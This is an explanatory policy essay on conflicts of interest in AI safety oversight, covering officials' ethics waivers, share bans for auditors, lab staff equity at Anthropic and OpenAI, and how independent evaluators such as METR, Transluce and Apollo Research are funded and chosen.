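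Weiss reported that David Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, had sold more than $200 million of crypto holdings, at least $85 million of it his own (*U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood*, 2025). In June, Axios (2025) reported on a White House memo describing his sale of holdings in leading AI companies and big cloud providers, including xAI and Meta. Yet Sacks and his firm still had more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public (*Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments*, 2025).

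Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called Sacks's waivers "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a presidential pardon issued in advance. She objected that they lacked rigorous analysis and let him profit from his position. The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar* reported that the crypto waiver covered any conflict in matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry, and that Trump had fired the head of the Office of Government Ethics a month earlier.

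Sacks replied on his podcast that the job had substantially reduced his net worth because he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments. He also said that the ethics office had approved the waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments. Friends in the technology industry, including Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, praised his work and attacked the newspaper, but Benioff defended Sacks's ability and did not address the waivers.

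Both sides could be right about the money, because Sacks may have given up a fortune by selling and still have had a lot to gain from what he kept. The statute gives no figure for a "substantial" interest and does not specify whether to compare the interest with the official's wealth or with an ordinary person's. A billionaire who keeps $5 million in AI start-ups has at most 0.5% of his wealth in them, but that stake is more than 300 times the $15,000 exemption. A flat ban on holding any stake would remove the need to decide whether an interest is substantial.

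The public also could not verify the waivers' factual claims, according to a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website, because Sacks's financial disclosure report was not public. Senator Warren's office (2025) described a bill that would have made such reports public, required the ethics office to agree to each waiver, and forced Sacks to recuse himself from more matters. The bill would still have allowed waivers, so some of his strongest critics in Congress were asking for less than a flat ban.

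Recusal would have been hard to apply to Sacks, because an AI adviser's job is mostly AI policy. A ban on holdings would have forced him to choose between the job and hundreds of stakes in private companies, which are difficult to sell quickly. But it might not have changed his advice, since a venture capitalist who sincerely believes that state AI laws are harmful will probably still believe it after selling his shares. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and an opponent of Sacks's policies, told NPR that he had a bigger problem with Sacks's judgement than with his conflicts.

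Sacks has since left the post. By July 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), he was co-chair of the President's council of science and technology advisers. The looser test for waivers applies to members of federal advisory committees.

### What an auditing proposal and AI laws ask for

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest proposal for AI safety audits. Its contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, though they do not all endorse every claim in it. The main text recommends that individual auditors have "no direct financial stake" in the companies they assess, as in financial auditing.

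A footnote limits the ban to lead auditors, because many experts on frontier AI own shares in the labs and excluding all of them could leave too few auditors. Lead auditors must also disclose indirect conflicts, and everyone else involved in an audit would disclose any equity they hold.

If five people on a team of 12 own shares in the lab, a full ban would leave seven. The paper's version would keep all 12, provided that one of the seven without shares was in charge. But the five shareholders could still design tests and interpret results, and the lead auditor might lack the expertise to notice a biased choice. The paper acknowledges that a lead auditor could be a "front" for a subcontractor who does all the real work, but argues that this could happen under any conflict rule and that requiring lead auditors to sign their findings may help, as it has in financial auditing.

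Brundage and colleagues also recommend cooling-off periods for people moving between auditors and labs in either direction. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many experts, a recent lab employee could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical question. Public registers would list auditors' affiliations and financial stakes, and auditors would have to justify and prominently disclose any departure from normal practice.

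For audit firms, the paper opposes results-based pay and heavy reliance on one client's fees. Other industries often consider a firm too reliant on a client that provides 10% or 15% of its annual fees. An auditor that worked only for frontier labs would need at least seven clients of equal size to keep each one under 15%. Because there are so few frontier labs, the paper suggests that a higher limit may be necessary, or that auditors could take on other kinds of work.

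Existing AI laws are less specific about what evaluators may own. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, created a scientific panel to advise on general-purpose models. Article 68 requires its experts to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models and to declare their interests publicly. The Article itself sets no limit on shareholdings and leaves the AI Office to set up procedures for managing conflicts. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it has no rule on whether those third parties can own the developer's shares.

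### Drafting a ban for AI

Anyone drafting a ban for AI evaluators has to decide which companies it covers. It should obviously cover the lab under review, and it should also cover the lab's direct competitors, even though Rule 2-01 does not. When a lab is part of a larger publicly traded company, as Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, the ban has to cover the parent's shares because the lab has no shares of its own.

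The labs' large shareholders are harder to classify. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon owns one in Anthropic, but both companies also have huge businesses of their own. Suppose a company worth $2 trillion owns 15% of a lab worth $800 billion. Its stake is worth $120 billion, or 6% of its own value. An evaluator with $50,000 of that company's shares has an indirect exposure to the lab of

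$50,000 × 0.06 = $3,000.

If a bad report cut the lab's value by 10%, she would lose about $300. But $50,000 in a venture fund with 60% of its money in the lab would give her $30,000 of exposure. The SEC's test for linked companies handles this difference fairly well, because it depends on whether the stake is material to the shareholder and whether the shareholder has significant influence over the client. An AI version would work better if somebody published a list of the companies that met the test, so that evaluators did not have to work it out themselves.

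The case for including chip suppliers on the list is much stronger for officials who set policy for the whole industry than for someone testing a single model. Suppose one lab accounts for 5% of a chip maker's sales, and a delayed release cuts the lab's orders by a tenth, so the chip maker loses 0.5% of its sales. If its share price falls by the same proportion, an evaluator with $50,000 of its stock loses $250. Now suppose an official is considering a rule that would halve chip purchases by all AI companies, which together account for 60% of the chip maker's sales. The chip maker would lose 30% of its sales and, on the same assumption about its share price, a $50,000 holding would lose $15,000.

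The ban should cover options and short positions as well as shares, or an evaluator could profit from exaggerating a fault. It should also cover funds that specialise in AI and private vehicles set up to hold lab shares.

An evaluator that bans financial stakes must then decide who the ban covers. The SEC's definition would cover an evaluation team, the outside experts it consults, its supervisors up to the head of the organisation, and their spouses and dependants. At a large accounting firm, this leaves thousands of employees free to own a client's shares. METR has only about 25 technical staff, and those not on a project may be asked to help at short notice. A small evaluator would find it simpler to cover everybody. If 15 of those 25 people had spouses, the organisation would need to check 40 people's investments, which is manageable.

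Recruits from the labs need a transition rule because many will arrive with private shares they cannot yet sell. The SEC's 30-day limit for inherited shares starts only when the owner has the right to sell. An AI rule could copy this, but the recruit would have to stay off assessments of that lab and its competitors in the meantime.

### Index funds

An evaluator who obeys the ban may still own AI companies through a pension or an index fund. Suppose she has $300,000 in a broad index fund, and one listed company that develops frontier models makes up 8% of it. Her exposure to that company is

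$300,000 × 0.08 = $24,000.

If her report cuts the company's share price by 3%, she loses $720, the same as if she owned $24,000 of its shares directly. The two American rules nonetheless treat these holdings very differently.

| Holding | Under the financial auditors' rule | Official reviewing that company | Official writing a rule for all frontier labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $24,000 of a listed lab's shares | Banned | Must step aside or get a waiver | Allowed, if holdings in all affected companies total $50,000 or less |
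| $300,000 in a diversified index fund, 8% of it in the lab | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| $500 of a private lab's shares | Banned | Must step aside or get a waiver | Must step aside or get a waiver |
| $300,000 in a fund that specialises in AI | Depends on how diversified the fund is | Must step aside or get a waiver | Must step aside or get a waiver |

The exemption for index funds makes more sense as a protection against insider trading than against bias. Selling a whole fund is a clumsy way to profit from secret news about a company that makes up 8% of it. But the $720 matters just as much to the evaluator whether she owns the shares directly or through a fund.

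A stricter rule could cap exposure through funds at the $15,000 that officials may own directly. If a fund had 8% of its assets in one company, the evaluator could then keep up to $187,500 in the fund ($15,000 ÷ 0.08). But she would have to check the company's weight regularly, and a rise in its share price could put her in breach overnight, so the ban would lose much of the simplicity that makes it appealing.

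Critics of a ban can also point out that AI exposure is now spread through the whole stock market. Suppose labs, their big shareholders, chip makers and data centre suppliers make up 40% of the same fund. The evaluator then has $120,000 in companies that depend on AI, and she would lose $24,000 if they all fell by 20%. She could therefore lose a large sum if the AI boom ended, even if she owned no shares on the prohibited list.

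For most evaluators, owning AI companies through a broad fund matters less than it seems, because a report on one model is unlikely to move the whole sector. The Office of Government Ethics similarly notes that the effect of official decisions on stock prices is often speculative, because so many other things influence the market. A broad fund also contains banks, hospitals and retailers that could suffer if a dangerous model helped criminals attack their computer systems, so the evaluator's savings give her some reason to be cautious as well as some reason to be lenient. Many of the people who rely on her report have pensions invested in the same companies, so her holdings do not set her apart from them as lab shares would.

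The objection is stronger for a senior official who can restrict the entire industry. She could move her savings into funds that exclude AI companies, or into short-term government debt, which federal officials can own in any amount without a conflict under 18 U.S.C. 208. If shares returned 7% a year and government debt 4%, moving $300,000 from shares to government debt would cost her about $9,000 a year. Only a few officials have that much power, so the government could afford to compensate them.

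## The case for letting lab safety staff keep equity

People who defend staff equity think it would be a mistake to make safety staff give up stock, even though frontier labs are rich enough to compensate them. Their main concern is who would then take the jobs. Stock is a large part of pay at a frontier lab. Suppose a lab offers a researcher $400,000 in salary and $600,000 a year in stock to make its models more capable. If a safety job at the same lab pays only the salary, she gives up 60% of her income by taking it. Some researchers would do that, but the lab would lose those who care about both safety and money, and they may include many of the strongest candidates.

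Replacing the stock with $600,000 in cash solves only part of the problem. If the share price doubles while the stock vests, her colleague's grant is worth $1.2 million a year and she still gets $600,000. She would do better than her colleague if the price fell, but people who join a fast-growing lab presumably expect it to keep growing. Safety teams also compete with other teams for computing power and executives' attention, and colleagues might treat a team on different pay as outsiders.

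An employee who gave up her stock would still depend on the company. Her managers would set her salary and decide on her promotion, and most of her friends might work there. But for senior staff, stock can easily matter more than salary. Someone earning $400,000 a year who loses her job and takes six months to find a similar one loses $200,000 in pay. If she owns $10 million of stock, a 3% fall in the share price costs her $300,000.

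Defenders also argue that nobody should mistake lab staff for independent judges. A listed company's finance chief usually owns its shares, and investors accept this because the outside auditor is not allowed to own any. Anthropic follows the same logic when it lets its employees keep their equity but tells outside evaluators not to hold any.

This argument depends on how good the outside checks are. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) observed in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that outside assurance still mostly missed the risks from labs' internal use of models before release. Embedded evaluators have since narrowed that gap, but there are too few of them to watch every decision, and the lab's own staff are the only check on decisions no outsider sees.

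### How staff hold stock at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, when its shares began trading on Nasdaq after an offering at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI was still private in July, when Reuters' *Anthropic mulls mandatory employee stock trading plans after IPO* described the two companies as racing to go public.

Existing shareholders sold 23,648,646 shares in Anthropic's offering. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026), each of the seven co-founders sold 3,378,378 shares for about $280 million. Their sales add up to exactly the total, so no other employee sold shares in the offering itself.

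MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reported that current and former employees and consultants, along with directors and officers other than the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading. A lock-up covers the rest. More of the locked-up shares, not all of them held by employees, become available for sale on four dates between December 15 and February 2, and another 1.7 billion after the company reports its annual results. The releases continue over the next year.

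EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) adds that the filing capped first-day sales at 10% of the group's locked-up securities. If 315 million shares is the full 10%, the group holds about 3.15 billion shares, options and stock units, worth roughly $260 billion at the offering price before subtracting the cost of exercising options. Split equally among 10,000 people, that would be $26 million each. Early employees surely hold far more than recent ones, but the $2 million holding used in earlier examples is probably too low for many safety staff.

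New employees must stay for six months before any stock vests, according to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left in September. In July, Reuters relayed a report that Anthropic was considering requiring all employees to sell stock through preset plans under SEC Rule 10b5-1. Employees schedule their sales in advance, so they cannot time one around a bad test result. Companies normally require such plans only of top executives and some finance and legal staff. The plans mainly address insider trading, and an employee's stake in the lab's success does not shrink until each sale takes place.

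According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the SEC before listing, everyone on staff except the co-founders gets Class E shares, which carry a vote on certain limited matters but no economic rights. A safety researcher paid in cash could therefore have the same say in these matters as her colleagues.

Many employees plan to give away much of their stock, and Anthropic matches their donations. Relatively early employees get a three-to-one match on up to half their equity, while later ones get a one-to-one match on up to a quarter. Anthropic reported a large non-cash expense in figures for prospective investors, and The Information's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* presented it as what this giving costs shareholders.

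Pledging shares to charity reduces an employee's personal stake but can increase what her chosen charities stand to lose. Suppose an early employee has $10 million of stock, pledges half and gets the full match in shares. She keeps $5 million, and the charities can expect $20 million. A 3% fall in the share price then costs her $150,000 and the charities $600,000. If she cares enough about those charities, the pledge may make her more reluctant to see the price fall.

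OpenAI's staff have held conventional stock since the company restructured in October 2025. Before that they had "profit participation units", which were claims on future profits. Staff have turned their equity into cash mostly through tender offers, including one in October 2025 in which current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI was dropping the six-month wait before new employees' stock begins to vest. A new employee who raises an awkward concern in her second month therefore has less to lose if she is fired.

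### Joe Carlsmith's equity

The most detailed public argument about safety staff and stock began when the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy in late 2025 to help shape Claude's character at Anthropic. When he announced the move, Carlsmith raised the conflict of interest himself. He planned to keep his spending low enough that he could afford to leave the company or see its stock fall, and he admitted that his judgement might still be distorted.

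A reader asked Carlsmith why he was comfortable taking equity at all. Carlsmith might have to conclude that further training or release was unsafe, and the reader thought an obvious precaution was to ensure that saying so would not lose him a fortune. Evidence about AI risk is usually ambiguous, so even an honourable person could talk himself into the convenient conclusion.

An Anthropic employee who owns stock replied that it hardly affected his decisions. When he argued internally for steps that would cost the company money, he did not notice himself thinking about his shares, and he had found it easy to pledge half of them to charity. He thought social pressures distorted his views far more, and that choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco mattered perhaps ten times as much as equity.

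Another reader objected that people are often unaware of what influences them, so not noticing a bias is poor evidence that it is absent. The employee accepted that outsiders had good reason to doubt him, but remained confident about his own case. Studies of experts with financial interests are a better test of such bias than introspection. The comparison with social pressure is also inconclusive, because a lab can stop granting an employee stock far more easily than it can change her friends.

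The employee's best argument was about donations. His colleagues own far more stock than he does and support similar causes, so even if he owned none, he would have almost as strong a charitable reason to want Anthropic to succeed. This is a good reply to the claim that refusing shares would make him neutral. But it applies only to people who share those causes, and it implies that a whole safety team could have the same bias even if some members owned nothing.

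Several commenters distinguished between persuading colleagues and persuading the public. Inside a lab, an employee with stock can tell colleagues that a delay will cost her money too and that they should delay anyway. But her stock makes it harder for outsiders to trust her when she says a model is safe. Some thought Carlsmith had more reason than most employees to refuse equity, because his visible independence might matter one day.

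Carlsmith replied that the conflict was real, and worst for leaders, who have the most stock and the most influence. He thought refusing equity would remove much of it, but the sums were too large for him to turn down casually. He wanted to donate, and he also gave weight to his family, his security and his freedom to choose future work. He decided to accept the stock for now and to give it up later if his role or the wider situation changed. Until the stock vested, he would still have a conflict, because he had to stay to receive it.

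He also set out four possible policies:

1. **No equity for anyone.** The lab pays everybody in cash. This covers the leaders and engineers whose decisions affect safety, but the lab would have to compete with rivals that still offer stock.
2. **Cash for safety staff only, at comparable total pay.** This protects recruitment better, although somebody has to decide which jobs count as safety jobs and what the missing stock is worth.
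3. **Lower pay for safety staff.** They lose the stock and get nothing in its place. Researchers who want to work on safety but also want to be well paid would have a reason to work on capabilities instead.
4. **Voluntary refusal.** The lab changes nothing, but colleagues and outsiders expect safety staff to turn stock down. The people who agree are likely to be those whom money influences least, so the policy would do little about the rest.

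Carlsmith was unsure which of these would be the best norm. The second seems the most practical for a small group of people, and it addresses the complaint that conscientious employees should not have to lose money to be independent. It would have to apply early, though, because an employee who already owns $10 million of stock still has a conflict of interest even if all her future pay is in cash.

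### Do shares give staff a reason to avoid disaster?

A more ambitious defence is that equity makes staff more careful about safety. A disaster would ruin the lab's share price, so an employee who must hold her shares for years has a financial reason to prevent one. An employee paid only in cash might care less about what happens after she leaves.

This argument works reasonably well for accidents that mainly hurt the company. If a security failure would drive away customers and halve the share price, an employee with $2 million of stock stands to lose $1 million and has good reason to insist on preventing it. The argument is much weaker when most of the harm falls on other people, because a shareholder can lose no more than her shares are worth.

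Suppose that releasing a model on schedule would raise the value of her $2 million holding by 10% if all goes well, while a disaster would make it worthless. If *p* is the chance of disaster, she expects to gain from the release whenever

(1 − *p*) × $200,000 > *p* × $2,000,000,

which is true for any risk below about 9%. Now suppose the public would gain $1 billion from a successful release and lose $100 billion in a disaster. The public is better off only if the risk is below about 1%. At a risk of 5%, she expects to gain $90,000 from a release that has an expected cost to the public of about $4 billion. Giving her more stock does not help, because her possible gain and loss grow in proportion.

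Stock options make the problem worse. If a safety employee has options to buy 100,000 shares at $80 each and the price is $100, she could make $2 million by exercising them today, or $4 million if the price rose to $120. She would make nothing whether the price fell to $80 or to zero, so the options give her no financial reason to prefer an ordinary bad year to a catastrophe.

Equity gives staff no additional incentive to prevent the very worst outcomes, because an employee who expects that a catastrophe would kill her already has a stronger reason to prevent it than the value of her shares. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*.

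Longer holding periods would stop a safety employee from hiding a problem and selling her shares before anyone found it, but they help only if she thinks the problem is likely to come out.

Ordinary market swings can also change the share price far more than any one safety decision does. Anthropic's first public trade was at $111.50, and three trading days later the shares closed at $81.91. Someone with $2 million of stock at the opening price lost about $530,000, nearly nine times the $60,000 she would lose if a damaging finding cut the price by 3%. A defender could reasonably say that one finding is a small financial concern for her by comparison. However, she may be able to soften the finding, while she has no control over the market.

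### Equity and speaking out

Stock can give an employee the freedom to speak. A researcher who has sold a few million dollars' worth can resign, criticise her old employer and live without a salary while she looks for work. Carlsmith counted this freedom among his reasons for accepting equity. Before she sells, though, stock can discourage her from leaving or speaking out. If she has a $4 million grant that vests evenly over four years and resigns after one year, she gives up $3 million.

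In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose equity that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who worked on AI governance, refused to sign and expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's net worth.

Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should never have been in its documents. Within days the company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it. The following month a group of current and former staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking labs not to withhold vested financial benefits from people who raised concerns about risk.

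The threat could silence people even though OpenAI never carried it out, because employees deciding whether to sign could not know that it never would. Defenders of equity can fairly reply that the fault lay in the contract, since a lab can grant stock without requiring former staff to keep quiet. Going public also weakens one remaining form of pressure. A private company can decide who may take part in a tender offer, and so whether a critic can ever sell her shares. Once the shares trade publicly and the lock-up has ended, she can sell them without an invitation from the company.

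Unvested stock still gives people a reason to stay, but it did not stop Jacob Coxon from resigning from Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of AI. He had worked there for four months, and his first shares would have vested two months after he left, at about the time the company listed. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. He spent the day of the listing at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters.

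His warning was more credible because he gave up the stock to deliver it, but that does not show he was right. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its rivals, and that his concern was what competitive pressure would do in the future.

Coxon still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Under a rule that counts shares in competitors, he had a conflict when he criticised Anthropic, since a scandal there could send customers to OpenAI. But his warning was about the whole industry. If the public believed him and governments slowed AI development, his OpenAI shares would probably fall too. Disclosure is useful here because a reader who knows what he owned can see that most of his message went against his financial interest.

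His case is also weak evidence about people with more to lose. Mills noted that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and presumably left after their stock vested. An employee with three years at a lab and millions still to vest is in a harder position than Coxon was, and nobody hears about those who decide to keep quiet.

### Cash pay, bonuses and internal audit

A lab could let most employees keep their stock and pay cash instead to the few who approve releases or write the final risk assessment. Suppose there are 30 of them and each would otherwise receive $5 million of stock a year. Replacing it would cost $150 million a year. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's cash on hand at $131 billion, about 0.1% of which would cover a year's payments. To offer these employees some of the growth their colleagues hope for, the lab could put the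 money into a broad index fund, with the holdings vesting on the same schedule as the stock.

The lab would also have to deal with the shares these people already own, which they may be unable to sell quickly during a lock-up. The policy would also do little about the founders, who have far more power over releases than anyone on a safety team. According to the S-1, a company that the co-founders own together has 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. Paying the head of testing in cash will not help much if a founder with billions of dollars in stock can overrule her.

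Changing bonuses is cheaper than removing equity. If a safety researcher gets $100,000 when a model ships on time, a delay costs her more than the $60,000 she would lose if $2 million of stock fell by 3%. A lab could instead base her bonus on whether her tests predicted the problems that users found after the release. Paying her for each fault she reports would be a poor substitute, because it would reward her for exaggerating.

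Internal auditors can also check the work of colleagues who own stock. The auditors are employees or contractors who examine whether a company's controls work, and they report to the board instead of the managers they review. Listed companies and banks commonly have them. At a lab, they could examine whether a release went ahead over safety staff's objections, who overrode those objections, and whether anyone rewrote the test results afterwards.

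Gomez and colleagues compare three ways to staff the audit function. An in-house team keeps secrets safer than an outside firm but raises more doubts about independence. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixture, where an internal chief auditor brings in outside specialists and controls how much each one sees. They also rate audits of governance matters, such as release approvals and escalation, as cheaper and less disruptive than audits of the models themselves. The EU's code of practice already requires signatories to make their board or an equivalent body responsible for assurance about how they manage systemic risks.

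The chief auditor should be paid only in cash, with the board setting the amount, or she will have the same conflict as the safety staff. The board may have that conflict too. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to be "financially disinterested", generally has the power to choose a majority of the directors. But the directors can own stock, and the group free to sell on the first day of trading included directors who were not founders. The auditor could also send her reports to the trustees, so that at least some of the people reading them had no money in the company. However, by Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and both groups own a great deal of stock.

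## The case for fixing who funds and picks the evaluator

An outside evaluator who owns no shares in a lab can still depend on it, because her employer needs contracts or access from the lab. On this view, rules about personal holdings do not address the larger incentive.

Take a firm that earns $1.5 million a year testing one lab's models. If a harsh report lowers the chance of renewal by 20 percentage points, its expected cost to the firm in the first year alone is

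$1,500,000 × 0.20 = $300,000,

which is five times what an evaluator with $2 million of the lab's stock would lose from a 3% fall in the price. The firm could take a shareholder off the assessment and give her work to a colleague. It can't do that with a conflict over its own income, because everybody on the payroll shares it.

Letting the lab choose its evaluator can distort the results even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose three evaluators, using different methods, would estimate the chance of a serious failure at 2%, 4% and 6%. A lab that knows their methods hires the first, who reports 2% in good faith, and the public never sees the other two estimates. No rule on shareholdings would catch this, because nobody involved has a conflicting investment.

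Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point to Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved its misleading accounts. Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing in 2000 and $27 million for other work. Federal rules already barred Andersen's audit team from owning Enron shares, but they did not address the $52 million in fees. Congress later gave the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors, though the audited company still pays.

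### Where evaluators get their money

METR turns down money from labs and their employees. It names its donors but doesn't say how much each gave. The donors include the UK's AI Security Institute, the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

METR accepts "significant free tokens" from the labs. Tokens are the units of text that models process, and labs charge for them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that tokens are the labs' main product, so millions of dollars' worth of them is a large gift even if METR would never resell them.

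The objection is weak for tokens that METR uses to test the donor's own model, because a bank examiner doesn't pay the bank for access to its records either. It is stronger for the free tokens that METR uses for general research and engineering, because METR would have to buy these or do less work if a lab stopped providing them. An evaluator could pay for that share itself, or at least publish its value.

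According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI, the auditing institute that Miles Brundage runs, similarly refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts credits from six companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Brundage said AVERI took no compensation for its audit involving DeepMind.

Apollo Research says charging market-rate fees is the right approach until the field has something better. It argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, as in older industries. An agreed fee is also easier for outsiders to understand than free credits. But a firm that depends on fees has to keep winning contracts.

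Transluce is unusually open about how much it receives in donations from lab staff. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that Anthropic employees provided 32% of its revenue in 2025 and OpenAI employees 6%, all as unrestricted donations from their personal holdings. Transluce is now assessing OpenAI, and it received more than five times as much from staff at Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, as from OpenAI's own staff. The policy requires Transluce to disclose such funding alongside its results, bars funders from controlling what it publishes, and removes anyone with a "significant" financial interest in a developer from evaluations of that developer.

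| Evaluator | Cash from labs | Free tokens or computing | Donations from lab staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses |
| AVERI | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses executives' money |
| Apollo Research | Charges a market rate | No rule in its published norms | No rule in its published norms |
| Transluce | Allows paid evaluations, but had done none by November 2026 | Accepts and discloses | Accepts; 38% of 2025 revenue |

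A ban on staff donations can also miss the people with the most at stake. METR must turn down $1,000 from an Anthropic engineer, but its published rule doesn't stop it from accepting $1 million from one of Anthropic's investors.

### Funders who have invested in AI companies

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, led the $124 million funding round that Anthropic announced in May 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, also invested. Tallinn is the main backer of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations have led to donations to METR. Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Schmidt and his wife, is also on METR's donor list.

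Moskovitz's connection is less direct. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, give through Good Ventures, a foundation that is the main funder of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Coefficient funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. Gyges adds that METR recently received $10 million from a Coefficient-funded programme at RAND, a research institute. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would end up at METR, but admits having no proof.

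The investments and grants are documented, but their influence on evaluations is inferred. Neither Gyges nor Bak-Coleman gives an example of a funder asking METR to soften a finding, and an investment made in 2021 doesn't show what the investor owns now. The incentive could still be very large. If a funder owns $1 billion of a lab's stock, a 3% fall costs him $30 million, enough to run a small evaluation group for a year or more. Even if he asked for nothing, evaluation staff who knew about his holding might worry that a harsh finding would endanger their next grant.

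Defenders of these funders can point to their behavior. Tallinn signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, which someone trying to protect an AI company's valuation would be unlikely to do. Forbes reported in 2025 that Moskovitz and Tuna had moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle, so they would no longer profit from it personally. METR also has many donors and can survive the loss of one.

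Bak-Coleman expected the reply about charitable vehicles. He objects that, whatever their intentions, the same billionaires still invest in AI companies and fund the charities that support evaluators. His main concern is whether the public will accept the evaluators as independent. A charitable vehicle leaves part of the problem in place, because a charity that owns Anthropic shares has more to give away when the share price rises.

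A funder could also be biased without caring about money. Someone who backed Anthropic because he thought it would be the most careful lab may prefer to fund evaluators who share that opinion, even after selling his shares.

### Goodfire's investors and its work for OpenAI

Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, in a funding round led by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, according to Goodfire's *Announcing our $50M Series A*. Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* describes the investment as Anthropic's first direct investment in another company.

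Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic, and so is Lightspeed Venture Partners, which also joined the round. Even if Anthropic sold its Goodfire shares, Goodfire could still have owners who profit when Anthropic does well.

These ties might make Goodfire harsh on OpenAI, but OpenAI's reported interest in buying Goodfire gives it a reason to be lenient. A founder with 10% of the company would have received about $500 million in a $5 billion sale, and might hope for another offer. Readers can't tell which incentive is stronger, or whether either one affects the work.

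Goodfire can answer that it turned OpenAI down. Its assessment is also mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who want to find faults in their training runs and would soon notice bad advice. This is a good defence of Goodfire as a contractor, but a weaker defence of including it on a list of independent assessors, because OpenAI's researchers are not the people who need reassurance.

The four assessors that OpenAI chose also have ties to one another. Menlo's announcement lists Lee Sharkey, a co-founder of Apollo Research, on Goodfire's team. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member, was a founding adviser to Transluce, according to Bak-Coleman. If all four reach the same verdict, it may be partly because they come from the same small community.

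### Testing the critics against METR's findings

Gyges argues that METR would fail the independence rules for accountants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. Several prominent METR employees used to work at Coefficient, which Holden Karnofsky led before he joined Anthropic. Gyges also thinks METR's staff of about 35 is far too small to check a company with thousands of employees, and suggests that METR ask an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly.

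METR's reports contain quite a lot that Anthropic would dislike, which suggests that these ties have not made METR unwilling to embarrass the company. In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and had reservations about several of its claims (METR, 2026). METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the argument in a second Anthropic report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

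METR's November assessment was more awkward. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version of the report, Anthropic conceded it might plausibly have passed that level. METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR published this two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. Gyges, writing in September, could not have taken it into account.

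The findings are good evidence that METR doesn't simply protect Anthropic, but weaker evidence that it would publish something seriously damaging. In both March and November, METR criticised the reasoning or the details but agreed with Anthropic about the overall level of risk. A finding that a model was too dangerous to use would harm the company far more. The reason METR has never made such a finding may be that it would have been false, but nobody outside has enough evidence to check.

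Bak-Coleman's argument about public trust also survives, since METR could be right every time and still look too close to the labs.

### Access that a lab can withdraw

METR's staff know that Anthropic can send them away, as Gyges observes, whereas a bank can't dismiss a government supervisor. Losing access to unreleased models makes an evaluator's reports much less valuable to donors.

So far, METR has not lost access because of its criticism. Anthropic let METR staff in as embedded evaluators in October, after METR's critical reviews in the spring. This is encouraging, but a lab might reasonably tolerate an evaluator that disputes its arguments while accepting its conclusions. A better test would be whether METR kept its access after a report that delayed a release.

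Evaluators can do some work without a developer's permission. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists three evaluations of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen that involved no help from the companies. This works for models the public can already use, but not for one that exists only inside a lab.

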